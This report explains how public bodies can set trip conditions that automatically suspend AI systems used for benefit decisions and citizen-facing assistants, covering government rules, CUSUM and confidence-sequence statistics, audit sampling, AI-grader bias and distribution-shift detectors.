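# When to suspend an AI system automatically in public services: choosing the trip conditions

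## What automatic suspension is and what current rules require

Public bodies use AI and other automated systems to assess benefit claims, flag suspected fraud and answer citizens' questions. These systems can go wrong after they enter service, for example when a data feed breaks, an update introduces an error, or applicants no longer resemble the people whose cases the developers used for testing. Automatic suspension is one way to limit the damage. The public body sets a rule in advance, called a trip condition, and the system stops operating when an observable signal crosses the rule's threshold, without anyone having to decide at the time.

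Engineers call the same device a circuit breaker. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide, *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, describes breakers that slow a system down, shut it off or pass its work to a backup. It also lists how breakers fail. A threshold set too tight causes false trips, which suspend a system that was working acceptably and can do more harm than the faults they guard against. Missed trips, in which the system goes on doing unacceptable harm, happen when the threshold is too loose, and a slow decline can stay below the threshold for a long time while the damage adds up.

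The rest of this report uses an invented example with illustrative figures. A benefits agency runs a learned model that reads claims and flags some of them for investigation. The model makes 10,000 decisions a week, each on whether to flag a claim, and flags about 500. An investigator then looks into each flagged claim, which takes around eight weeks, and only the investigator can reduce or end a benefit. When the model works as it did in testing, 5% of its decisions are wrong, counting both honest claims it flags and bad claims it lets through.

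### The five parts of a trip condition

The rule "Suspend the model if its error rate gets too high" is too vague to be a trip condition, because two officials could disagree about whether to act on it. A usable rule has five parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The quantity the agency watches | The share of decisions that experienced caseworkers judge wrong when they re-examine a random sample without seeing the model's answer |
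| Measuring window | The period, or number of cases, over which the agency measures the signal | 400 decisions from one calendar week, with the checks complete by the next Wednesday morning |
| Threshold | The value at which suspension follows | 36 or more wrong decisions out of 400, which is 9% |
| Scope of the suspension | What stops, and what happens to the work | The model issues no new flags, and flags that no investigator has opened lapse. Benefits continue. Staff choose claims to investigate from tip-offs and a random draw |
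| Reset | The conditions and authority for putting the system back | A senior official outside the model's own team signs, after a written account of the cause and two weekly samples with 24 errors or fewer, taken while the model scores claims but nobody acts on the scores |

In a normal week, the caseworkers would find about 20 errors among the 400. At the threshold, the model would be getting about 900 of its 10,000 weekly decisions wrong, compared with the usual 500. The rule is slow. Even if the first sample caught a fault that began on a Monday, the model would have made about 14,000 decisions by the time it stopped on the Wednesday of the following week. The interval between the start of a fault and the trip is called the detection delay. It can be measured in days or cases, but cases are usually the better unit because each one involves a person.

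Agencies can easily leave out the scope and the reset rules. If the scope isn't stated, nobody knows whether a trip affects flags already in investigators' queues. The scope must also name the fallback during the suspension, which could be staff, an earlier version of the software, or a hold on decisions. Without reset rules, the team that runs the model could switch it back on an hour later, or it could stay off for a year because no one has the authority to restart it.

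A system suspension takes the automated process out of use, whereas a payment suspension stops a citizen's money while somebody checks the claim, as in the British child benefit checks of 2025. A system suspension is meant to cut short this kind of harm, but halting the system does not restore payments that have already stopped. If the invented agency also stopped people's benefits as soon as the model flagged them, a trip would protect next week's claimants but leave several thousand earlier ones without income, unless the scope of the suspension included restarting their payments.

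A trip also differs from an alert, which goes to a person who may act on it, put it aside or never open it. A false alert does little harm, so an agency can tolerate many of them, but officials who have dismissed a dozen are likely to dismiss the next. A trip turns the system off until somebody makes a case for turning it on again, which is its only advantage over an alert and also the reason a false trip does more harm.

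### Three candidate signals

Error rates are the most direct evidence that a model is doing harm, but in benefit administration they tend to arrive late, because the agency learns whether a flag was right only when the investigation closes. With a label delay (the time between a decision and learning whether it was correct) of eight weeks, the model would make 80,000 more decisions before the first results of a fault came in. Appeals take longer still. Claims that the model does not flag may never produce a result, because nobody investigates them. The weekly sample in the table addresses both problems, but it takes caseworkers' time.

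Distribution shift becomes visible soonest. It is a change, since testing, in the cases a system receives or in how those cases relate to the right answer. The agency can compare today's claims with the test data the same day, before any investigator opens a file, although a change in how cases relate to the right answer may not show up in the claims. Most changes do not matter. A new rule on self-employment, for example, might bring in thousands of unfamiliar claims that the model handles well. The agency wants to catch harmful shift, which raises the error rate beyond its stated tolerance, but it cannot tell from the claims alone whether a shift is harmful. It also cannot detect every fault this way. If a programmer reverses the cut-off score by mistake, the model flags the wrong people even though the incoming claims have not changed.

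Complaints and calls fall between the two in timing. People cannot object to a decision they have not heard about, so contact begins only when letters arrive, perhaps a week after the flag, and builds over the following days. The useful measure is the contact rate, which is the number of calls or complaints from affected people divided by the number of open cases. Dividing by open cases stops a busy month from looking like a faulty one, but it can also hide a fault. If an error doubles the number of flags, calls and open cases may both double, and the rate will barely change. The rate also depends on whether people understand the letter, can get through, and dare to complain to the office that pays them.

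How useful each signal is depends on what the system does to people. A wrong adverse decision, such as a debt, a penalty or a stopped payment, gives the person affected a reason to call. Someone who is overpaid usually has no reason to call, and may not know about the error. A system that approves payments can therefore overpay people for months without a single complaint, though people it wrongly refused would still call.

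The fallback also differs between systems that make adverse decisions and systems that pay people. A hold on new debts and penalties leaves citizens where they were and costs the government some money, while a hold on new payments leaves people without money for rent. An agency can therefore reasonably accept more false trips on the first kind of system, and using a single threshold for both would be a mistake. The invented service is of the first kind, and an investigator reviews its flags before anyone incurs a loss.

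### Which systems the rules cover

Australia, the European Union, the United States and Canada all have government-wide texts that bear on when an agency must stop an automated system. Whether these texts cover the invented service depends on their definitions, which differ more than one might expect.

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules in memorandum M-25-21. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people. Uses presumed to qualify include deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit and detecting fraudulent use of government services. An agency that determines a listed use is not high-impact must submit that determination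 in writing to its Chief AI Officer and publish a summary. Human oversight does not by itself exempt a use, such as a model that flags claims for an investigator to decide. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of advocacy and finds that both require minimum practices.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This would probably include a fraud-flagging model. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems.

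Simpler programs can fall outside current rules. Vought excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. The Digital Transformation Agency applies its *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) to AI for administrative decision-making, but lists "automated decision-making" and robotic process automation as out of scope. Agencies may still choose to apply the standard to them. A scheme like Australia's Robodebt, which calculated debts by a fixed rule, could fall outside both texts.

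Canada's rules have the wider scope. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers rules-based systems as well as machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision. This wider scope is more sensible for suspension, since losing a benefit harms a claimant just as much whether the cause is a faulty rule or a faulty model.

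### Who must stop a system, and when

The plainest duty to stop an AI system is in the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to give the people overseeing them a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. *Article 26*, published online by the European Commission, requires the deployer (here, the benefits agency) to monitor the system on the basis of the maker's instructions. If the agency has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the maker or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay, and it must suspend use.

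That obligation is strong, but it applies only once a person has formed the view that triggers it. A trip condition would help, because the agency would have written down beforehand what counts as a reason. The obligation might also discourage the agency from writing anything down. Once a threshold exists, crossing it is evidence that the duty to suspend and report has arisen, so an official who would rather avoid that duty has a motive to set the threshold high. Article 26 gives no conditions for resuming use.

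Vought asks American agencies for a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level" until they have brought it back into compliance, which is at least the beginning of a rule for resuming use. It separately requires agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices, which include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a route of appeal. Agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document that they follow these practices, so the deadline has passed. This second duty concerns procedure more than results, so an agency with all its assessments in order could run a model with a poor error rate and still argue that it complies.

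A Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver within 30 days, certify it again each year and publish a summary. The public record is a real check on waivers. But an agency that no longer employs enough people to do the work by hand could truthfully say that stopping the model would impede its operations, so the lack of a fallback would become a reason to keep using it.

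Of these texts, only the Australian standard describes an automatic stop. Its Criterion 123 says agencies should have a way to return a system to its last stable version after a failure. *Statement 36*, the part of the Digital Transformation Agency's standard that contains the criterion, pairs automated rollback for a "pre-defined critical failure" with human analysis of any failure that does not meet the trigger. This division is sound but not mandatory. The standard separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do, and Criterion 123 is a "should". Automated rollback appears in an explanatory note, and such notes are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, an addendum on agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) leaves the existing requirements in place.

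Rollback is also useful in fewer cases than suspension. It helps when a new release caused the problem. If claimants have changed, the previous version may do no better, and the agency will have to give decisions to staff or put them on hold instead.

Canada's 2023 directive relies on keeping a person in the process and does not require suspension at a given signal. At the higher impact levels, a human must make the final decision. For those levels, the directive also required continuity plans in case the automated system became unavailable. Of these texts, that requirement comes closest to addressing who would do the work. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, omitted the continuity requirement. The Secretariat has since revised the directive.

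### Who chooses the number

All three candidate signals appear in the monitoring rules. The Digital Transformation Agency requires monitoring of performance and drift against pre-defined metrics, of reliability, including error rates, and of unintended consequences, for which it suggests channels where people can give feedback or contest outcomes. American agencies must design their monitoring to detect changes in the context of use or the associated data, which amounts to watching for distribution shift, and must offer the public a way to comment where appropriate. In Canada, the 2023 text called for monitoring of outcomes "on a scheduled basis". Amendments proposed in 2024 would have had departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, and take corrective action on what they found.

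An agency can monitor a signal without committing to a response, and none of these provisions on monitoring and stopping contains a numerical threshold. In the Australian standard, defining thresholds for alerts is only a "should", so an agency could satisfy every "must" about monitoring without deciding what error rate counts as an emergency. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* does use percentages, but it bases them on a questionnaire about a project's design and likely effects. It scores the project on 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, then places it in one of four impact levels, from 0–25% for the lowest to 76–100% for the highest. The score determines which safeguards the department must adopt, but it does not change when the live system starts making mistakes.

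The agency that runs the system therefore chooses the threshold, with some help in Europe from the maker, whose instructions for use are the natural place to state a figure. Canada's 2023 directive assigns this responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that uses the system, or to another person named by the department's head. Leaving the choice to the agency makes sense because the tolerable error rate for a fraud flag has little to do with the rate for a translation tool, and no central office could set both. The drawback is that the person who picks the threshold is also responsible for the backlog when the system stops.

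That person will find few existing figures to use. The Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a medical diagnostic system that halts if its error rate exceeds 2% or its confidence in a prediction drops below 85%, but does not explain how it chose either number. A 2% limit would suspend the invented service's model almost every week, because the model gets 5% of its decisions wrong even when it is working normally.

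## Error rates: the statistics of setting a threshold

A threshold has to be above the system's normal error rate, but false trips can still happen because the number of errors in a sample varies by chance. An agency that tests a new sample every week takes that risk 52 times a year.

In a normal week, the invented service's caseworkers find about 20 errors among 400 decisions. They would find 28 or more in roughly one normal week out of twenty, so a threshold of 28 has a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Many researchers accept that rate for a single test, but the agency would run this test every week. Over a year, the chance of no false trip is 0.95^52, or about 7%, so the agency would have a 93% chance of suspending a working model at least once.

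The agency's threshold of 36 avoids this. A working model reaches 36 errors in about one week in 1,700, which is a 3% chance over a year. But the high threshold makes the rule less sensitive. If the true error rate doubled to 10%, about three weekly samples in four would reach the threshold, but at 8% only about one in four would. The rule also ignores earlier weeks. A model with 34 errors in every sample, 70% more than normal, would never trip it, although three such weeks in a row would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

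### The cumulative sum method

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one case to the next. It comes from industrial quality control, and the agency must first choose two numbers, the normal error rate and a rate it considers unacceptable. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, set out the procedure, which for audited decisions runs as follows:

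1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Give each audited case a score: the logarithm of how much likelier its result is under the unacceptable rate than under the normal rate.
3. Add the score to the total. If the total would fall below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Suspend the system when the total reaches the threshold, *h*.

As a formula, the total after case *n* is

Zₙ = max(0, Zₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)])

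where xₙ is the result of the audit (wrong or right), and f₀ and f₁ are its probabilities under the normal and the unacceptable rate.

Suppose that the normal error rate is 5%, the unacceptable rate is 10%, the threshold is 10, and the agency can audit 200 cases a week. An error is twice as likely at the 10% rate as at 5%, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the total. A correct decision is slightly less likely (0.90 against 0.95), so it subtracts 0.054. It takes about 13 correct decisions to cancel one error. While the model works normally, the total falls by an average of 0.017 per case and stays near zero. At a 10% error rate, it rises by an average of 0.021 per case. Without the reset to zero in step 3, two good years would build up a large negative total that errors from a new fault would have to cancel first.

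Dividing 10 by the average climb gives a detection delay of about 480 audited cases, or two and a half weeks. Flynn and Yoo's upper bound, which allows for the worst possible history before the fault, is about 600 cases. In two and a half weeks the model makes about 24,000 decisions, and about 1,200 more of them are wrong than usual. In return, the average run between false alarms is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000 cases, which is a little over two years of audits.

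Lowering the threshold shortens the delay in proportion, but it shortens the run between false trips exponentially.

| Threshold | Guaranteed minimum for the average run between false trips | Approximate actual run | Average detection delay at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 cases (under a week) | 8,500 cases (10 months) | 240 cases (1.2 weeks) |
| 7 | 1,100 cases (5 weeks) | 65,000 cases (6 years) | 340 cases (1.7 weeks) |
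| 10 | 22,000 cases (2 years) | 1.3 million cases (over a century) | 480 cases (2.4 weeks) |

The third column uses a standard approximation due to the statistician Abraham Wald, and it differs enormously from the guarantee beside it. Gaps like this are common. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) reports simple experiments on another kind of detector, in which false-alarm rates were orders of magnitude below the bound. An official who took the 22,000 for an estimate would set the threshold too high, and the detector would then raise far fewer false alarms than intended but respond more slowly than needed. For the invented service, 7 looks like a better choice than 10, since one false trip in six years is tolerable and each week of delay adds about 500 wrong decisions.

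Simulation gives a more direct answer than either column. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which describes software for monitoring hospitals, simulates 200 hospitals and chooses the limit that holds false alarms to 5% over a year.

These figures assume that the normal error rate is 5%. If it is 6%, the run between false trips at a threshold of 10 drops from 1.3 million cases to about 37,000 cases, or three and a half years. Testing the model on 1,000 cases would not be enough to tell 5% from 6%. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) covers this sensitivity to the starting rate and gives the CUSUM in a form that is easier to explain to officials. Each error adds 1 to a running total, and every case, right or wrong, subtracts a fixed allowance, here 0.072. The total tends to rise only while more than 7.2% of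 decisions are wrong, so a lasting increase from 5% to 7% would take months to trip the rule.

### Two decades of hospital alerts

English hospitals provide the best record of a CUSUM in a public service. Since 2007, Imperial College London has sent them alerts when deaths in one of 122 diagnosis and procedure groups stay above the expected number. To limit false alarms, the designers set each chart's threshold for a 0.1% chance of one in a year. But with 122 charts for each of about 135 hospital trusts, there were more than 16,000 charts. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* that chance alone could produce up to 17 alerts a year, and could account for 49 of the 255 alerts generated from 2011 to 2013. A benefits agency with separate charts for each region, benefit and age group would have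 the same problem on a smaller scale. With 50 charts and a 2% annual risk of a false trip on each, it should expect one false trip a year.

These alerts led only to a letter, sent after a unit at Imperial had reviewed each one. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) found a median of 15 weeks between an alert crossing the threshold and the letter. Of 154 alerts that the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, had pursued, 69% led hospitals to find care that they could improve, but half involved errors in how staff had coded the records. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborns' health scores, advises investigators to check the data first. An automatic trip leaves no time to do this beforehand, so the agency should make the data check the first step of the reset. A suspension caused by a clerical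 mistake in the audit could then end within a day.

The hospital data also give a reason to require a written account of the cause, as well as clean samples, before a reset. Mortality risk fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but much of the fall came before the letters could have had any effect. Cecil and colleagues point out that figures which reach an extreme by chance tend to return to normal without help. After a false trip, the next two samples will therefore probably look good whatever the agency's engineers have done.

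### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Officials may prefer a statement about the error rate itself, for example that it is now above 7% with 95% confidence. An ordinary confidence interval supports such a statement only if they fix the sample size in advance and look at the results once. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports simulations with six equally good AI models. A standard method at a nominal 5% error level wrongly found differences between some of them in 3–4% of runs when applied once, and in 30–51% when applied 200 times as results came in. A test designed for repeated looks made this mistake in 1.6% of runs.

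Such tests are based on confidence sequences, which are series of intervals recalculated as each case arrives. The chance that *any* interval in the series misses the true value stays below a chosen level. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use this property to design an alarm. They calculate an upper limit for the model's original error rate from test data and add a tolerance. After each live case whose correct answer is known, they update a lower limit for the live error rate. The alarm sounds when this lower limit passes the upper limit plus the tolerance. If the live error rate never exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system is at most the level they chose, however often anyone checks. The method doesn't assume that the mix of cases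 stays the same. It also works when correct answers arrive late and in batches, though late answers can delay the alarm.

The guarantee makes alarms slower. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tested a confidence sequence on 4,290 streams of data, and it missed the true value in only one stream, although the nominal limit allowed misses in 5%. Such a wide margin delays alarms. The method caught 98.6% of the artificial increases in error of two percentage points or more within 5,000 cases, but the invented agency would need 25 weeks to audit that many.

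A second weakness is slow detection in systems that have run well for a long time. Where the error rate can change, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the average since monitoring began. Suppose the agency has audited 20,000 cases at a 5% error rate and the rate then jumps to 10%. The overall average will not pass 7% until the agency has audited another 13,000 cases, which takes more than a year. The usual remedy is to start a new test at every case and trip when any of the tests does. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) builds this idea into a CUSUM that works without exact knowledge of the error distributions before and after the change. The threshold on its logarithmic scale is again 10, which guarantees an average of at least 22,000 cases between false alarms.

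With restarting, the agency can no longer promise that a working system will probably never trip, only that false trips will be far apart on average. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), controlling the chance of any false alarm often slows detection. For a service that will run for years, a few false trips are better than slow detection, so a CUSUM or a related restarting method is the right tool. A confidence sequence suits a trial of fixed length, or the first weeks after an update. To compare accuracy before and after an update, auditors need to check only the cases where the old and new versions give different answers, because accuracy can't differ on the rest. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, a median of 24 checked cases was enough to clear one type of minor update.

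### Results that arrive late, or never

Every method so far assumes a stream of audited cases. Agencies often have only the results of their routine work, such as closed investigations and appeals, which arrive late and cover a selected group of people.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the label delay a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years for medical predictions. One commercial technique estimates accuracy during this period from the model's own stated confidence. If the model reports 90% confidence on a group of cases, the software counts 90% of them as correct. Solozobov notes that this works only while the stated confidence remains accurate, and a change in how cases relate to the right answer can make it inaccurate. The estimate then tends to be too high. Tests for distribution shift, covered in the next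 section, are another substitute for the missing labels.

Suppose that each week 200 of the invented service's 500 flags fall on honest claimants, and the model also lets through 300 bad claims. If it began to miss twice as many bad claims, the increase would not appear in the closed investigations.

Right and wrong decisions also take different amounts of time to come to light. Investigations take around eight weeks on average, but this could mean six weeks when the claimant really was ineligible and doesn't contest it, and twelve when an honest claimant has to gather bank statements and employers' letters. As long as nothing changes, each week's closed cases contain the right mixture, because slow cases from earlier weeks make up for the recent ones that are still open. But if a fault starts adding 100 wrong flags a week, the closed cases will look the same as before for twelve weeks. An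 agency that plans around the average delay, instead of the delay for wrong decisions, will expect news of the fault a month too soon.

If investigators clear honest claimants quickly and take longer to prove fraud, the bias is reversed. The first results make a new service look much worse than it is, and a trip condition based on them would suspend it unnecessarily. Grouping cases by the week of the decision and waiting until nearly all of a group has closed removes the bias in both directions but lengthens the delay. The order in which officials closed cases also affects the figures from the British child benefit checks of 2025, discussed later.

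Appeals are a worse guide to the error rate. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 debts, 100 people appeal, and 60 of them win. The appeal success rate is 60%, but the error rate among all debts could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on how many of the debts that nobody appealed were wrong. People who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, more money at stake or better access to advice, while others pay debts they do not owe because the letter frightens them. Changes in appeal results over time are also hard to interpret. A new legal advice centre could raise the success rate without any change in the system, and a more threatening letter could reduce the number of reversals while errors increased. The appeal and review figures from Michigan's unemployment system, discussed later, are a real example.

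Reversals still have one sound use in a trip condition, which is to set a minimum for the error rate. Sixty successful appeals are 60 known errors, so the error rate is at least 6%. If the agency's limit is 5%, it has enough evidence to suspend the system without knowing anything about the 900 people who did not appeal. However, a low minimum does not show that the system is working well.

### What a random audit repairs, and what it costs

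A random sample includes people who never appealed and claims that the model never flagged, and caseworkers can start reviewing it the day after the decisions. This removes the selection problem and most of the delay. In the invented service, the audit detects a doubling of the error rate in two and a half weeks, long before the first investigations opened after the fault are due to close.

If each check takes 45 minutes, 200 checks take 150 hours, the full working week of four caseworkers. Detection delay is inversely proportional to the number of cases audited each week. Auditing 480 cases takes almost ten weeks at 50 cases a week and just over one week at 400. To reduce the number of checks needed, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predictions to choose which records to verify. Its method typically reached its target precision with substantially fewer checks than competing methods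 that also allow the results to be examined repeatedly.

How quickly checks can detect a rise in errors depends on the number of cases checked, and hardly at all on their share of the caseload. Britain's Home Office has used an AI tool since April 2026 to summarise interviews for all its asylum caseworkers. In its pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants this tool and a related search tool suspended, investigated its use, drawing on ministers' letters and freedom of information responses. According to its report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July and found a higher error rate than in the pilot. If the invented agency checked the same share of its decisions, that would be 30 a week, and a doubling of errors would take 16 weeks to detect. The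 asylum checks had already found a higher rate, and if the Home Office had fixed a threshold before the launch, for instance at the pilot's 9%, it would have known in advance what to do about such a result.

A simple random sample can be slow to reveal a rise in harmful decisions when such decisions are rare. In the invented service, only about 10 of the 200 audited cases are flagged. If the model began to flag 400 honest claimants a week instead of 200, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to only 7%, below the allowance of 7.2%, and the CUSUM would take about 19 weeks to trip. The agency could detect the change sooner by auditing 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims a week and keeping a separate total for each. The share of flags that are wrong would rise from 40% to 57%, and a CUSUM designed for that change would trip after about 170 flagged cases, in less than two weeks. The same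 four caseworkers could do the work. Dividing the sample this way is probably the cheapest improvement for any agency whose system makes or prompts adverse decisions.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they overlook one wrong decision in five and wrongly reject one correct decision in fifty, a true error rate of 5% will appear as 5.9% and a true rate of 10% as 9.8%. The agency should therefore take its normal rate from several weeks of its own audits, not from the developer's tests. Auditors also can't detect some errors from the file alone. An honest claim can look suspicious on paper until someone telephones the claimant, so auditors need to investigate part of the sample beyond the file, and the label delay applies again to those cases.

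### Assistants that answer citizens' questions

An assistant that answers questions about benefits or visas makes no decisions that anyone could overturn. People who receive a wrong answer may act on it without ever learning that it was wrong. The operator therefore has to estimate the error rate from test questions with known answers or from graded samples of real conversations.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, relies on both. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that the government opened it to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and announced it publicly in May. In Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the developers put its accuracy at 90% across all topics, up from 76% at the earliest measurement. Experts and automated tools grade the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets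 every standard of published guidance, so many of the "inaccurate" answers are incomplete rather than wrong. In a pilot with 2,670 questions, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338. A random sample of that size would measure 90% accuracy to within about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than precise enough for a trip condition. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes continuous live monitoring that flags possible problems for people to review, so the monitoring is an alert in the sense used here.

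A fixed set of test questions is useful mainly after updates. The operator can run thousands of them overnight, without waiting for labels, and block a new version that does worse. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) provides 22,066 questions and answers built from the government's website. But results depend on the question format. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which used more than 8,000 questions on British public health guidance, the best models of the time scored above 90% on multiple choice and lower when they had to write an answer, as an assistant does. Averages can also hide weak areas. The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on the CitizenQuery questions and concluded that high variance and "long tails" undermine trust. The magazine Tax Adviser reported that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tried GOV.UK Chat on tax questions and found that accuracy may still be limited. Test sets also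 go out of date when the facts change, such as a benefit rate in April, and the stored answer stays wrong until somebody corrects it.

Only graded samples of real conversations show how the assistant is doing with the questions people actually ask. Experts are slow and expensive, so operators increasingly use a second AI model as the grader, and its mistakes distort the result in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse a grader that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. With such a grader,

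measured error = 0.7 × true error + 0.1 × (1 − true error)

so a true error rate of 5% appears as 13%. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the measured rate rises only to 16%. The formula can be reversed: subtract 0.1 from the measured rate and divide by 0.6, and the true rate comes out again. The two grader accuracies must come from a calibration sample that people have graded as well.

A steady bias is a minor problem for a trip condition because it can be built into the threshold, but a changing bias is worse. If an update to the grading model made it reject 13% of correct answers instead of 10%, the measured error rate would rise from 13% to 16% even though the assistant had not changed. The operator would see the same rise if real errors doubled. The operator should therefore freeze the grader's version and repeat the calibration whenever that version has to change. Lee and colleagues show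 that their correction remains valid when the assistant's accuracy changes, provided that the grader misjudges correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before. An influx of questions on an unfamiliar subject could change those rates.

Calibration also takes a lot of human work. In one example, it took about 200 human-graded answers to narrow the uncertainty interval to just under ten percentage points, which is still too wide to separate an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. Lee and colleagues asked when a fixed number of human grades is better spent on calibrating an AI grader than on grading answers directly. By their formula, if an assistant is 90% accurate, calibration is the better choice only when the AI grader is right about 93% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. They tried seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between AI answers,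 and none was good enough to beat direct human grading, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Graders have improved since, and each operator has to measure its own.

A sensible arrangement is to have the AI grade every answer, have people grade a random sample of a few hundred a week, and base the trip condition on the human grades. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) proposes sending people the cases on which the AI grader is least confident. That improves individual grades, but those cases are harder than average, so the operator must not add them to the random sample when calculating the error rate.

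### When an error-rate trip is sound

This kind of trip works best for sudden, severe faults, provided that a caseworker can tell from the file whether a decision was right. With a threshold of 10 and a starting score of zero, fifteen wrong decisions in a row are enough to suspend the system. If the agency audits 40 cases every working day instead of 200 at the end of the week, a release that gets everything wrong on Monday could be suspended by Tuesday. The delay then depends on how quickly caseworkers review the files rather than on the statistics.

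The trip will be late in small services, even if every decision is audited perfectly. A programme that makes 30 decisions a week needs 16 weeks to distinguish a 10% error rate from 5%. The trip will also be late where the right answer depends on a future event, such as whether a claimant predicted to find work within six months does so, because no sampling method can shorten that wait. In both cases, an official should review each adverse decision before it takes effect, because the trip will come too late to protect the people whose cases are decided first.

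An error-rate trip misses errors that come from faulty material the auditors and the system both rely on. If another department supplies a wrong income figure, and the caseworkers auditing the debt check it against that figure, they will mark the debt correct. They will also miss the error if the guidance they apply misstates the law. The agency could audit a thousand such debts a week and still record an error rate close to zero.

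## Distribution shift: what detection experiments show

An audit takes caseworkers' time, and its results come days after the decisions. A check for distribution shift needs only the incoming claims, so a computer can run it every night at little expense. If such a check could also identify which changes cause errors, it would make an excellent trip condition. Several research groups have tried to build a check that does this.

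### Three types of shift

Cobb and Van Looveren distinguish three types of shift by what changes and what stays the same. All three could occur in the invented service.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of cases, while the right answer for any given case stays the same | A factory closes, and thousands of its former workers claim |
| Label shift | The share of each outcome, while the cases within each outcome look the same as before | Bad claims rise from 6% to 12% of the total but look like earlier bad claims |
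| Concept shift | The right answer for a given case | Parliament raises the savings limit, so people just above the old limit now qualify |

A shift of any type can raise the error rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. In a normal week, the invented service's model misses 300 of the 600 bad claims among its 10,000. If the number of bad claims doubled, the model would miss about 600, and its error rate would rise from 5% to nearly 8%. If the number halved, the error rate would fall below 4%.

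Concept shift is the hardest to detect. When Parliament raises the savings limit, the same people may keep submitting the same claims, so nothing in the claims shows that the model's answers are now wrong. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that no method can detect pure concept shift without labels, meaning the right answers for at least some cases. Real changes often combine different kinds of shift. In a medical example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, an epidemic changes how many patients have a disease, while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms.

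### Detectors that react to any change

The simplest detectors compare new cases with old ones and sound an alarm when the two sets differ. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets, including census incomes, credit defaults and images of tissue samples. The models were prior-fitted networks, a recent type of AI model for tables of data. Seven of the shifts were harmful, which here meant that accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, and the other seven were harmless. Each detector examined 128 cases at a time and was set to give false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches.

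A standard test called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares each set of cases as a whole, caught at least 91% of the shifted batches on six of the seven datasets with harmful shifts. But it also sounded an alarm every time on five of the seven datasets with harmless shifts. On one of the harmless datasets, a set of census incomes, the shift made the model 9.4 points more accurate, yet 12 of the 15 detectors sounded an alarm on practically every batch.

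On average across the datasets, this test flagged 94% of harmful batches and 83% of harmless ones. If a benefits agency saw nine harmless shifts for every harmful one, a trip condition based on the test would produce about eight false trips for each justified one. Nobody has published the real ratio for benefit claims, but new rules, seasons and local layoffs change the mix of claims all the time.

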